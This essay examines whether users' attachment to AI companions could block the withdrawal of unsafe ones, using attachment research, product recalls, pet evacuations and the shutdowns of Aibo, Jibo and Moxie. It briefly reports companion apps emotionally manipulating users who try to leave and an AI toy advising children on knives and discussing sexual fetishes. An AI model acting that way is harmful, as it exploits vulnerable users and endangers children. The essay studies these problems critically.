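# Emotional attachment as an obstacle to withdrawing unsafe AI companions

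## AI companions, attachment and the ways a companion can be withdrawn

An AI companion is a chatbot or robot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Companies sometimes conclude that their companions are unsafe. In October 2025, after a fourteen-year-old user had died by suicide and under pressure from lawyers and regulators, Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, announced that it would bar everyone under 18 from open-ended chat. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that several users called the ban "absolute hell". With any companion, the people most exposed to harm may be those who rely on it most, and they have the most reason to want to keep it. If their attachment can stop a provider from withdrawing an unsafe system, or lead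 to its return in another form, that attachment is a safety problem as well as a source of grief.

How many people this concerns depends heavily on how companion use is defined. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a broad count, based on a survey that Elon University ran in May 2026. It reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet had turned to a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven social or emotional purposes. The most common purpose was to amuse themselves, which 66% of these users had done. Only 20% had sought company when lonely, and 9% had used a chatbot for romantic chat. 31% considered their chatbot a friend. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. The 24% amount to about one in fifteen adult internet users, which is probably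 closer to the share that a withdrawal would hurt.

Using AI as a companion appears to be common among young people. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had done so (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who had were lonelier, though Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led to the AI use or resulted from it.

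Most of these people do not use specialist apps. *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (Novak, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew finding that half of American adults use chatbots but only 3% use Character.AI. In the Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT. Companionship is also a small part of what people do with such assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. A company that retires a general-purpose model may therefore be ending companionships it never intended to offer.

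### Attachment theory applied to chatbots

John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, described attachment as a control system, rather like a thermostat. An infant keeps track of whether a protective adult is available. When danger, tiredness or separation puts that in doubt, the infant cries, clings or goes looking, and settles once it feels safe. Later psychologists extended the idea to bonds between adults. Four markers identify an attachment: the person seeks closeness to a particular figure, turns to that figure for comfort under stress (the "safe haven"), explores more confidently because the figure is there (the "secure base"), and suffers when the figure is gone ("separation distress").

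De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of AI companions show all four features of attachment. On closeness, users of Replika, an app that gives each user one persistent companion, rated their relationship with it as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below all their human relationships. On separation, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and less only than a pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed than they would be at losing the other products, which suggests that the mourning they expected was different from consumer annoyance. On comfort, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, although in another study daily texting with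 a randomly assigned human peer helped more. De Freitas concedes that the evidence is thinnest for the companion as a secure base, which rests on findings such as a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university.

Companions may also engage people's caregiving system, which prompts them to protect someone who seems to be in need. An audit that De Freitas cites found that all five major companion platforms it covered used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who quits then gives up a source of comfort and also seems to be abandoning someone. If that account is right, some of the resistance to withdrawing a companion comes from product design and would weaken if companies removed those lines.

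Khan and Blagrove (2026) argue in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* that nobody has yet shown a tie between a human and a robot to meet the classical criteria for attachment. To show this, they want researchers to observe people seeking out the machine under threat and exploring more freely in its presence. For a social bond, the weaker category, they ask for evidence that a person prefers this particular machine to an available alternative and responds to it physically, for instance with a smaller rise in stress hormones. Most existing work relies on questionnaires. In one review they discuss, all thirty studies used subjective measures and sixteen lasted less than a day. They add that self-report is especially weak evidence with chatbots, because a program that remembers a name and a shared history will prompt people to use the language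 of a relationship whether or not they have formed a bond.

The objection weakens strong claims about what companions do for people. It matters less for withdrawal, where the practical question is whether a person will accept a substitute, and the secure base has little bearing on that. Khan and Blagrove themselves mention bomb-disposal operators who named their robots and in some cases refused a functionally identical replacement, asking for their own unit to be repaired. They also accept grief over closed apps as evidence for parts of a bond. A looser kind of attachment is enough to raise the problem, one in which a person seeks closeness to the companion, turns to it for comfort and is distressed by losing it.

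### One-sided bonds and ambiguous loss

Psychologists often call the bond parasocial. Horton and Wohl introduced the idea to describe the relationship-like but one-sided interaction between audiences and media figures, according to *Loneliness to consumption intention*. A viewer may feel close to a newsreader who doesn't know the viewer exists. The label fits chatbots imperfectly, since a chatbot answers and adapts to what the user tells it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* takes up a definition of a relationship based on mutual influence, under which a person and a chatbot have one. But the care remains one-sided, and so does the power, because the company can change the companion overnight without the user's consent and the user has no comparable power over the company.

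Such changes often cause what grief psychologists call ambiguous loss, in which the lost one is neither fully present nor fully gone, as families of people with advanced dementia experience. After an update, the companion may keep its name, face and chat history but respond so differently that it seems unfamiliar. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who closely read about 800 posts from five Reddit communities, found that users who thought the change was reversible tended to keep trying to repair it. One repeatedly fed archived conversations back into the system and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop". Users who thought the loss was final were more inclined to reflect on it and move on. Because the study covered only people who chose to post about their loss, the pattern may not hold for the majority who didn't.

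The grief can also be lonely. Mourners usually depend on others to acknowledge their loss, but a person who has lost a chatbot may get ridicule instead of condolences. When the people around a mourner do not recognise the loss, psychologists call the grief disenfranchised.

### What a persona consists of

The companion that a user recognises, with its name, character and manner, is a persona, and no single file contains it. Each time the user writes, the service typically assembles a text out of standing instructions, selected memories and the recent conversation, a language model generates a reply to that text, and safety rules limit what may come out. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* ("When an AI companion company dies", 2026), describes these layers and points out that a product update can alter any of them without the user's knowledge. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026),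 in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled thirty events in which a platform changed or ended people's companions, and their examples reach every layer:

| Layer | What it contributes | A change to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How the companion phrases things and reacts | Character.AI brought in a new model, and users found characters repetitive and unlike their earlier selves |
| Instructions | Name, background, temperament | Character.AI removed personas based on copyrighted characters |
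| Memory and history | What the companion can bring up from the past | Chai, a companion app, experimentally cut visible chat history to 14 days |
| Safety rules | Which subjects and kinds of intimacy are open | ChatGPT redirected some emotionally distressed conversations to other models |

In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) used a software fault to study one layer, the persona instructions, separately. A personal agent called Paul, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had begun to refer to Paul as somebody else. The surrounding software supplied the persona instructions when a session began but dropped them whenever the session resumed, while keeping the conversation history. Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault on purpose. With the instructions present on every turn, the agent failed in none of 20 sessions. Without them, and after one or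 more automated check-in messages, it failed in 37 of 40. The persona returned in all ten sessions where the instructions were restored.

The persona survived in all 20 sessions where a rich exchange with a human came just before the instructions disappeared, so conversation can sustain it for a while. Its loss could also be hard to see. Of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered after the user objected, 17 still identified themselves as Claude when asked who was speaking. The experiment covers one model and one working assistant, but it shows that keeping the complete chat history does not guarantee that the persona survives.

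In the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues read, many users described the companion as a being separate from the company's systems, either held captive by them or able to leave. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," which is another companion service. On this view, an exported chat log and a character description carry the companion's "essence". 爱范儿 is sceptical, arguing that a log records what the character once said but cannot determine how it will answer next. Users who rebuilt characters from the Chinese chatbot Doubao on other services found that the voice, way of speaking and memory were all different.

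A modest technical change can feel like a death to the user. Do and colleagues use the term "relational discontinuity" for the loss of something the relationship depended on, which can happen while the service is still running. For example, an engineer who replaces the model changes one component, but that component may have been what made the companion recognisable to the user.

### Who holds the switch

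Withdrawal can take several forms. A shutdown ends a whole service, and a model retirement ends public access to one model, usually in favour of a newer one. A safety update changes a running system to make it less harmful, for instance by adding a filter. An access restriction blocks some users, such as minors. In a recall, owners are asked to return, repair or stop using a product.

Which of these ways of withdrawing a companion will work depends on where the system runs. The provider of a cloud service can shut it down because the model runs on computers that the provider owns or rents, and users cannot keep it going by refusing to cooperate. Other companies may also be able to interrupt the service. Do and colleagues record a companion service that lost its connection to a model because of the upstream supplier's terms, and another whose iPhone app stopped working after its removal from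 Apple's store.

If a robot works offline, its maker can publish a warning or stop selling parts, but the robot keeps working until its owner switches it off, so a recall succeeds only if owners act on it. When a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) can be downloaded, no one can shut down every copy. Even if the developer deletes the original, copies on private computers will still run unless their users stop them.

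Nearly everything known about companion withdrawals comes from services that a provider could switch off. The 30 events that Do and colleagues compiled come from 19 platforms, only one of which is a companion robot. There is little evidence about companions that a provider can't switch off, where a user's refusal would matter most.

### How attachment could defeat a withdrawal

Users might refuse or evade the withdrawal of a companion. The owner of a robot can ignore a recall notice, and a teenager locked out of a chatbot can log in through an adult's account. Both are plain failures of compliance, because people keep using a system the provider meant them to stop using.

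The provider might also give in to pressure from attached users, who are often paying customers and complain in public. It can postpone the change, reverse it, or grant legacy access (continued use of the old version for some people or for a limited time). When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed the older GPT-4o, users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company brought the older model back. This shows that users can get a withdrawal reversed, but OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as part of a product upgrade, so it doesn't show that they can do the same when the withdrawal is for safety.

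After a companion is withdrawn, users may rebuild it elsewhere, which is called migration. When the companion app Soulmate announced its closure in 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks gathered accounts from 58 users and found people trying to recreate their companions on other platforms. Whether migration defeats the safety aim depends on the source of the danger. If the source was the old model or the absence of filters, a companion rebuilt on a stricter service may be safer than the original. If it was the user's dependence, or instructions the user copied across, the danger may persist after the move. Moving to an unfiltered model on a home computer could leave the user worse off than before and beyond the reach of any later update.

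Distress alone does not prevent a companion from being withdrawn. It is a harm that providers have reason to reduce, but a person can be heartbroken and still stop using the system. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who had played a prince in a chat app, with a female knight as his protector. He noticed how much of his time the game was taking and chose to uninstall it. Afterward he wrote, "Now I feel empty."

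## Recalls of ordinary products and evacuations with pets

Many people ignore recalls of products they have no feelings about. Roughly four in ten recalled American cars are still unrepaired more than a year after a free repair becomes available. If the same share of owners kept a recalled companion robot, that alone would not show that attachment was the reason. Attachment matters to compliance only if people are more likely to keep a companion than a comparable product with no personality.

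### How many people respond to a recall

The best recall figures are for vehicles. An American carmaker that recalls a model must notify owners by post, offer a free remedy and report its progress to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency calculates the completion rate by dividing the number of vehicles repaired, or inspected and found sound, by the number recalled, leaving out those exported, stolen or scrapped. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives a rate of 61% by the fifth quarter of reporting for vehicles that the major makers recalled between 2010 and 2022. The best year was 2022, at 69%. Repairs continue after the fifth quarter, but an industry analysis in Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026) finds that long-term completion levels off between 75% and 87%.

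For household goods, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) uses a "correction rate", the number of products corrected divided by the number recalled. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, gives an overall rate of 65% across 865 closed cases. This rate includes stock that manufacturers and shops still held, which they can pull without persuading anybody, so it isn't directly comparable with the similar figure for cars. Correction rates are much lower for products that have reached people's homes. *Recall Reality* (2024), by the product-safety charity Kids In Danger, looked at children's products recalled in 2022 and found that companies had corrected an average of only 22% of the items in consumers' hands. The charity could get adequate data for just 34 of 96 recalls, and the companies that blocked disclosure tended to have the largest recalls, so the true figure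 could be quite different. CPSC's *2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025) sets a target response rate of only 43% for all recalls.

A low correction rate can understate how many people have stopped using a recalled product. *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, points out that someone who hears about a recalled fast-food toy may throw it away, which removes the hazard but leaves the toy counted as uncorrected. Other owners never hear about the recall, and some hear about it but keep using the product. In a report to Congress on 32 recalls, the CPSC noted that consumers may do this, sometimes more carefully, if they think the risk is low. The correction rate doesn't distinguish between these three groups, though only the last has refused to comply.

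### What gets people to respond

Most of what is known about raising response rates concerns information and effort. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), based on a literature review and interviews with 27 organisations, identifies five main influences on whether owners get a recalled car repaired: convenience, how dangerous they think the defect is, whether they know about it, whether parts are available, and the age of the car. According to NHTSA, about 80% of vehicles get the remedy when carmakers have it ready within 60 days, compared with about 50% when owners must wait a year.

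Contacting owners individually works better than a public announcement. Williams reports that recalls with direct notice have been the most effective, and one carmaker told GAO that its completion rates rose by 150% to 350% after state motor vehicle departments began sending the notices. More parents and caregivers also got rid of recalled items when companies offered a refund or a replacement, according to a Kids In Danger survey that WHIO-TV covered in 2024.

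The recall of Takata air bags, which had killed 27 people in the United States by 2023, suggests that persistent outreach can raise completion rates. Some makers had a very poor response at first. Mercedes-Benz had fixed 12% of its Takata vehicles by the fifth quarter of the recall, compared with 70% in its other recalls, although many of the Takata cars were old and parts were scarce. Under pressure from NHTSA, the makers contacted owners at least monthly, used graphic images of the danger, and offered loan cars and repairs at people's homes. GAO credits these and other methods with raising completion to almost 80%.

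Some car recalls now require almost nothing of the owner because the maker can fix the car with an over-the-air software update. NHTSA officials told GAO that these recalls have very high completion rates. Most AI companions are more like these cars than like a car with a faulty air bag, which has to be taken in for repair.

### The Galaxy Note 7 and remote disabling

Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 is a useful test of remote disabling because many owners liked the phone and Samsung eventually made it unusable. The phone launched in August 2016, and within weeks some batteries overheated and caught fire. In September Samsung and the CPSC recalled about a million phones in the United States. Owners could choose a refund or a replacement, and Samsung said about 90% of those who responded were choosing another Note 7. Then replacement phones caught fire too. In October the recall grew to all 1.9 million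 phones sold in the country, Samsung ended production, and the US government banned the phone from aircraft.

Samsung's public statements allow a rough comparison of return rates with the steps it took:

| Date of statement | Step at the time | Share returned or exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | First recall, with new Note 7s as replacements | About half of the first million US phones |
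| Early November 2016 | Update limiting the battery to 60% of its charge | Nearly 85% of US phones |
| December 2016 | Announcement of an update to stop US phones charging at all | More than 93% of US phones |
| January 2017 | Disabling updates under way in several countries | More than 96% worldwide |

Most owners had given up the Galaxy Note 7 before Samsung restricted it. They had strong reasons to, because the danger was vivid, they could get their money back, and they could no longer fly with the phone. Returns were still rising when each update arrived, so we can't tell from the figures how many people the updates persuaded. But the 7% of the 1.9 million phones that hadn't been returned came to more than 130,000, any of which might catch fire. Their owners had already ignored weeks of warnings, and blocking the phones from charging was a way to end the danger without waiting for them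 to agree.

The mobile network Verizon at first refused to send out the December update, saying it could leave customers without a working phone over the holidays, perhaps in an emergency. It relented in January. Even then, Verizon said thousands of its customers were still using the phone, and it planned to redirect all their outgoing calls to customer service, except those to 911.

Remote disabling can therefore achieve a compliance rate that persuasion alone rarely reaches. But it requires every company in the chain to cooperate, and it may endanger people who rely on the product. Cloud-based companions are even easier to disable, and even physical robots have stopped working when their makers shut down the servers. We can therefore learn little from such shutdowns about whether users would have complied voluntarily.

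### A treadmill that owners could keep

The recall of the Peloton Tread+, an expensive treadmill with a screen for exercise classes, let owners keep the machine. In April 2021 the CPSC warned people with small children or pets to stop using it, after reports that it had pulled children underneath, killing one. Peloton called the warning misleading. In May the company apologised and agreed to recall about 125,000 machines. By then it had received 72 reports of people, pets or objects being dragged under the rear of the treadmill, including 29 reports of injuries to children.

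Owners of the Peloton Tread+ could return it for a full refund or have Peloton move it to a room that children couldn't enter. The company also added a software lock that required a passcode, and in 2023 it began offering a guard for the rear of the machine. Keeping a Tread+ was probably a small risk for an adult living alone, but not for a parent who left it unlocked in a playroom. Counting only returned treadmills would miss that difference and make the recall look less successful than it was.

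Peloton's safety lock at first worked only with a paid subscription, so owners without one could no longer run on their treadmills. Peloton waived the fee for three months while it worked on a fix. Some of the anger that follows a safety update may therefore come from losing something the owner had paid for, rather than from attachment.

### People who stayed for their pets

The best evidence that attachment can be strong enough to make people defy a safety order comes from disasters. When Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans in August 2005, many shelters would not accept animals, and rescuers often made people leave their pets behind. The Associated Press reported that a police officer took a small dog from a boy about to board a bus outside the Superdome, and that the boy cried "Snowball! Snowball!" until he vomited.

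The most quoted figure comes from a 2006 poll for the Fritz Institute, a disaster relief charity, which found that 44% of those who had not evacuated stayed at least partly because they didn't want to leave their pets. This is not the share who would have left if they had had no pets, since some of them may also have had other reasons to stay, such as having no car. When the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard surveyed evacuees in Houston shelters in September 2005, the main reasons people gave for staying were that they had no way to leave or had underestimated the storm.

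Comparing households with and without pets is a better way to isolate the effect of pets. Sebastian Heath and colleagues did this after a 1997 flood in Yuba County, California. They surveyed 397 households that had been under notice to evacuate. About 21% of those with pets had failed to leave, compared with about 16% of those without, a fairly small gap. Practical obstacles, such as having several animals, keeping dogs outdoors or not owning a cat carrier, explained many of the failures among pet owners.

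Congress responded to Katrina with the Pets Evacuation and Transportation Standards Act of 2006, which requires state and local emergency plans to account for people with household pets and service animals and allows federal money to go towards shelters that accept them. After Hurricane Irene in 2011, Melissa Hunt and colleagues questioned 90 pet owners and 27 other people who lived in mandatory evacuation zones to see whether pets still kept people at home. Pet owners were no longer more likely to stay, although many of those who did still gave their animals as a reason. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small and the study had no comparable group from before the law, so it can't show that the law caused the change.

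Hunt had also studied pet owners who lived through Katrina and found that losing a pet added to their psychological distress beyond the effect of losing a home. Some had obeyed orders to leave the animal behind, so there can be a good deal of suffering even when the evacuation rate is high.

An unsafe AI companion differs from a pet in a hurricane because the thing the person wants to save may be what is harming them. In a hurricane the hazard is the storm, so the authorities can get both person and animal to safety. The nearest equivalent to a pet-friendly shelter would be moving the companion's persona to a safer system, which does not help if the danger moves with it.

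### AI toys withdrawn from sale

AI toys raise both problems, since they are physical products in people's homes and children may come to treat them as friends. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG published tests of Kumma, a $99 teddy bear running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and sold by the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and in longer sessions it discussed sexual fetishes in detail.

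FoloToy suspended sales of all its products and announced a safety review, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. Within two weeks of PIRG's report, FoloToy was selling Kumma again, saying it had tested the toy and strengthened its safeguards. The company had not asked families to return the bears they already owned. It said it had delivered the new safeguards through its cloud system, which could also update those bears. The case was therefore closer to a safety update with a pause in sales than to a recall, and it does not show whether parents would have taken the bear away from a child who loved it.

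Ordinary recall systems are also poorly suited to this sort of danger. Kids In Danger says the CPSC protects people from choking, fire, electrical, chemical and mechanical hazards, and from other hazards that can injure children. A sexual conversation with an AI teddy bear doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

In February 2017 Germany's Federal Network Agency banned My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected doll that answered children's questions. It ruled that the doll was an illegal concealed listening device because strangers could connect to it over Bluetooth and hear or speak to a child. The ban covered possession as well as sale. The agency took the doll off the market and told parents to make it harmless themselves, but said it did not plan to take action against them, so whether a child gave up the doll depended on the parents.

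## Companion robots whose makers ended support: Aibo, Jibo and Moxie

Sony's robot dog Aibo, the tabletop robot Jibo and the children's robot Moxie all lost their makers' support for commercial reasons. No one had told the owners that the robots were dangerous, so people who kept theirs running were not defying a safety order. The cases still show what owners will do to keep a companion robot working after its maker ends support, and how much their success depends on whether the robot needs the maker's servers. An Aibo from the early 2000s worked without them, but Jibo needed online services for much of what it did, and Moxie needed them for nearly everything.

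### Aibo's repairs and funerals

Sony launched Aibo in 1999 and had sold about 150,000 of the robot dogs when it ended production in 2006. The software ran inside the robot, so existing Aibos kept working after Sony left the business. Over time, their joints failed and their batteries stopped holding a charge, and in 2014 Sony closed its repair service.

A-Fun, a company founded by former Sony engineers, took over many of the repairs. Nobody was making new parts, so the engineers took parts from broken Aibos donated by other owners. From 2015 the company also arranged funerals for the donated robots at Kofukuji, a Buddhist temple in Isumi, south-east of Tokyo. A priest chanted sutras over rows of robots, each with a tag naming the family it came from, and the engineers removed parts only after the service. Agence France-Presse reported that the service in April 2018 was for 114 robots, which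 brought the total to about 800. One owner had enclosed a note asking A-Fun to use the robot to help other Aibos.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites these ceremonies as evidence that people can suffer when a company stops supporting a companion product. The ceremonies are good evidence that some owners grieved, but 800 dogs is about 0.5% of those Sony sold, and nobody has traced what happened to the rest.

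The funerals also give some reason for optimism about a recall, because an owner who sends an Aibo to the temple has given it up. Some owners had probably kept a broken robot for years because they couldn't bring themselves to throw it away, and the ceremony gave them an acceptable way to part with it. A maker recalling a dangerous robot would want owners to part with it too, but would have to destroy the parts, whereas A-Fun used them to repair other Aibos.

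Sony returned to robot dogs in 2018 with a new aibo that relies on a paid cloud plan. In 2023 it began a "foster parent" programme in Japan that lets people give back a newer aibo they no longer keep. Sony refurbishes the robots and passes them on to places such as hospitals and care homes. Owners may find it easier to hand over a companion that will go to someone else than one that will be scrapped. Sony could offer this for an unsafe robot only if it first repaired the fault.

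If Sony had discovered a dangerous fault in the original Aibo after 2014, it could not even have counted on the robots wearing out, because the most committed owners already had a repairer who didn't need Sony's help.

### Jibo's spoken farewell

A company founded by the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal made Jibo, a small robot with a swivelling body and a round screen for a face. It reached homes in late 2017 and sold for $899. The company ran out of money the following year, and an investment firm bought its assets. In March 2019 the robots began playing a farewell message, followed by a dance. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) quotes the robot as saying that the servers were "going to be turned off soon" and "I want to say I've really enjoyed our time together."

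The holder of the company's assets decided on the closure, but owners learned of it from Jibo, in the nervous, apologetic character the company had written for it. The message gave them notice and a chance to say goodbye. It may also have made the closure feel more like a death, because Jibo appeared to know that it was about to end.

Accounts differ on when the services stopped. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* dates the shutdown to March 2019 and says the robot fell silent forever after the dance. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*, drawing on reporting by The Verge, says owners were still waiting for the servers to close on an unspecified date, which better fits the word "soon" in the message. The message also warned that interactions would become "limited", so its writers seem to have expected the robot to lose most of its abilities but not stop working entirely.

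The Verge found owners who were preparing to lose their robots, and one letter began, "Dear Jibo, I loved you since you were created." Systematic evidence about the families is hard to find. The most relevant study is *Death of a Robot* (2020), in which Elizabeth Carter and colleagues collected tweets about the end of several robots, including Jibo and the Mars rover Opportunity, and mixed them with tweets about dead people, animals and broken objects. They removed the identifying details and asked participants to guess what each writer was mourning, and participants mostly guessed a person. Yet few of the people who tweeted about Opportunity had ever been near it, and none had to give it up. This supports Khan and Blagrove's doubts about inferring a bond from people's words.

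Zhao and McEwen (2025) studied a different robot, one that reads with children, over a much longer period. They interviewed 19 families four years after the robot entered their homes. The families had often kept it, although the children had outgrown it as a reading partner. Like the Peloton treadmills that owners kept, an unreturned robot on a shelf might pose little danger, unless the fault was in something like the battery.

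Jibo's owners had little power over the outcome. In 2020 the Japanese telecommunications group NTT bought the technology to use in health care and education. Companies were abandoning home robots fairly often at the time. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* discusses three that failed in quick succession, and mentions two common explanations, competition from voice assistants and the lack of a compelling use.

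### Moxie's closure

Moxie was a blue robot with a large animated face, built by the Californian company Embodied for children aged five to ten. It cost $799, and Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* describes it as made with autistic children in mind. According to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), Moxie began with a series of "missions" that helped child and robot get to know each other. It then told jokes, played games and talked with children about their interests and feelings. All of this required a constant connection to Embodied's cloud service.

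In early December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. In its *Closing FAQs*, the company told customers that Moxie would probably stop working within days, though it couldn't give a date. It would give no refunds, unless a sale of its assets let it repay people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days. Customers paying by instalments would have to contact their lender. Embodied said that its terms of service let it stop at any time without notice, and that it was giving notice as a courtesy.

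Parents posted videos of their children's reactions. Longreads (2026) excerpts an article by Sara Harrison for MIT Technology Review, in which one child wails, "I don't want her to leave." A parent wrote, "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed." Another only hoped that the company would leave a couple of days to say goodbye. These posts show that some children were badly upset, but not how many, since parents had little reason to film a child who wasn't upset.

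Embodied also supplied a letter to help parents explain the closure. Its sender was the "Global Robotics Lab", the fictional laboratory that had sent Moxie into the world in the story the children knew. Parents had to decide whether to keep up this fiction. CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* describes a video in which one father instead tells his daughter that "the company ran out of money", that somebody might buy it, and that for now she should play with the robot as much as she can.

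### The work that fell to parents

Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, used the closure as a case study of how to end a companion product. They analysed Embodied's public messages and users' online reactions rather than recruiting families, so whatever children said reached them mostly through adults who chose to post it. Their main finding is that the company left the emotional, technical and communicative work of the shutdown to parents. Makers of social robots often design the first days with great care so that a bond will form, but give far less thought to the last days, a stage Cagiltay and colleagues call "offboarding".

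Their remedy is to design an ending that helps people detach from the robot in a healthy way. As Do and colleagues summarise it, good offboarding includes clear communication, emotional closure and some means of preserving continuity. These goals are reasonably compatible when a company ends support for commercial reasons, but continuity can conflict with the other two when a company withdraws a robot because it is unsafe. The company can still explain the decision and, if the robot is safe enough, give the child a last conversation, but it may need to prevent the companion from continuing in any form.

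The study also shows why a child's attachment hinders withdrawal differently from an adult's. Children bonded with Moxie, but their parents controlled the plug, the Wi-Fi and the money. Parents who hear that a robot is dangerous have a strong reason to remove it even if the child cries. But they then have to manage the distress, perhaps in a child who finds change especially hard, and some may decide that a small or unclear risk doesn't justify removing the robot.

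*I don't Want You to Die* (2025) analysed the views of 72 people in the United States on who was responsible for children's suffering after the Moxie closure. They held several parties responsible and disagreed along ideological lines about how to govern companion technology. The paper calls for shared responsibility backed by regulation, and for robots that can keep working without their manufacturer.

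### OpenMoxie and a second company

Owners also put pressure on Embodied. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reports that parents offered to pay higher fees, urged the company to release its software, and talked about buying it. Embodied had insisted in its FAQ that the cloud functions could not be replicated locally, but within weeks it announced that former technical staff were working on a way to do so. In the announcement, quoted in OSnews' *The Moxie child support robot gets new lease on life*, the company acknowledged customers' "heartfelt concerns" and said it had taken their suggestions seriously.

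The result was OpenMoxie, a program that runs on a computer in the owner's home and takes over much of the work of Embodied's servers. Each robot first had to download an update from the old servers, which Embodied kept running until the end of January 2025, weeks longer than it had first suggested. In a forum thread, *Moxie Christmas Miracle*, owners helped one another through the process. One found that the update kept reaching 10% and starting again. Another had moved house, missed the deadline and asked whether there was still any hope.

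Later a new company, Moxie Robots, which Kush Taneja founded in 2025 according to its *About Us* page, acquired the rights to the robot and began reactivating existing ones for a subscription. Families could therefore bring a Moxie back in two quite different ways. The details below come from DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's instructions, and from the FAQ of Moxie Robots:

| | OpenMoxie | Moxie Robots |
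|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On a home computer, with OpenAI handling speech recognition and chat | On the company's online service |
| Software the robot needs | Embodied's final update | A version from September 2022 or later |
| Cost | OpenAI credits, plus a suitable computer | $39 a month or $348 a year |
| What parents control | The schedule, which activities appear, and simple conversations they write themselves | An app in which they can tell Moxie what to change |
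| Who provides help | Volunteers | The company |

Neither restores quite the same companion. OpenMoxie lacks several of the newer activities, and its chat service sends a simple prompt to an OpenAI model. Moxie Robots warns that a reactivated robot will not remember the child or any past conversation, because the purchase did not include Embodied's data. A child might recognise the face and voice but find that their friend has forgotten them. Families may disagree about whether that is better than a silent robot.

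OpenMoxie removed the need for Embodied's servers, but owners who use it need an OpenAI account to have open-ended conversations with the robot. If OpenAI closed that account or retired the model Moxie uses, those conversations would stop or change.

The number of owners who took either route is unknown. Some people bought used robots after the closure, and *Tips for purchasing a Moxie robot from the M3GAN 2.0 movie*, a guide on the same owners' forum, warns buyers that a Moxie without the final update "might be a brick".

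Love for the robot may not fully explain this effort, because owners of car chargers, which no one grieves for, have done something similar. *Escaping the chains of tethered products* (Matias, 2025) describes a group, which Matias joined, that worked to save JuiceBox electric-car chargers after their maker left the American market. The group wrote software that intercepted the charger's network traffic and managed the device without the company's servers, while other developers designed a replacement circuit board. Public pressure had also persuaded the company to keep its servers on. Like the charger owners, Moxie's owners had paid hundreds of dollars for something that was about to stop working. They might have tried to save it even without being attached to it, though attachment may have made them more determined.

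### If Moxie had been dangerous

If Embodied had shut down Moxie because the robot gave children harmful advice, switching off the servers would have stopped every Moxie at once, but releasing OpenMoxie would then have undone part of that. Owners whose children were most attached would probably have been among the most eager to install it, and they could have kept using the robot with no company able to see what it said.

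But OpenMoxie existed because Embodied wanted it to. The company sent out the update that prepared the robots for local use, and its former engineers wrote the program. A company that believed its robot was harming children would have had good reason to refuse both. So OpenMoxie is evidence that a provider may help owners keep a companion when it has no safety reason to stop them, but not that owners could have overcome a provider determined to withdraw one. The JuiceBox project suggests that skilled owners might eventually do so, though most parents of young children would not replace a circuit board.

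Moving the robot to OpenMoxie might have removed a fault in Embodied's language model, but not a child's dependence on the robot. The local version could also introduce new dangers. In its *OpenMoxie Release* letter, Embodied did not guarantee that the software was secure, promised no patches, and left owners responsible for complying with the law. The DeSciL instructions include one contributor's set-up that lets devices connect without a password, which the contributor admits is generally a bad idea.

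The sale of the rights is a more serious problem for a safety withdrawal. Moxie Robots can reactivate robots with software more than two years older than Embodied's final update, so an owner who missed the January deadline may still get a working Moxie. Embodied no longer had any say in this. If it had withdrawn the robot as unsafe and then gone bankrupt, a buyer might have switched it back on unless a regulator or the terms of the sale prevented it.

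These possibilities complicate the case for requiring makers to leave robots in working order. In *What Happens When Robots Die?*, Aaron uses Moxie to argue for end-of-life standards, and the case is strong when a company has run out of money. A family that has paid $800 should not lose a harmless robot because an investor changed their mind. But if a robot can run without its maker, the maker cannot withdraw it. A standard could deal with part of this conflict by requiring makers that close for commercial reasons to release a version that runs locally, while allowing them to withhold it, or leave out the dangerous function, for a documented safety reason. Regulators would have to check that reason, since a company could otherwise invent one to avoid the expense.

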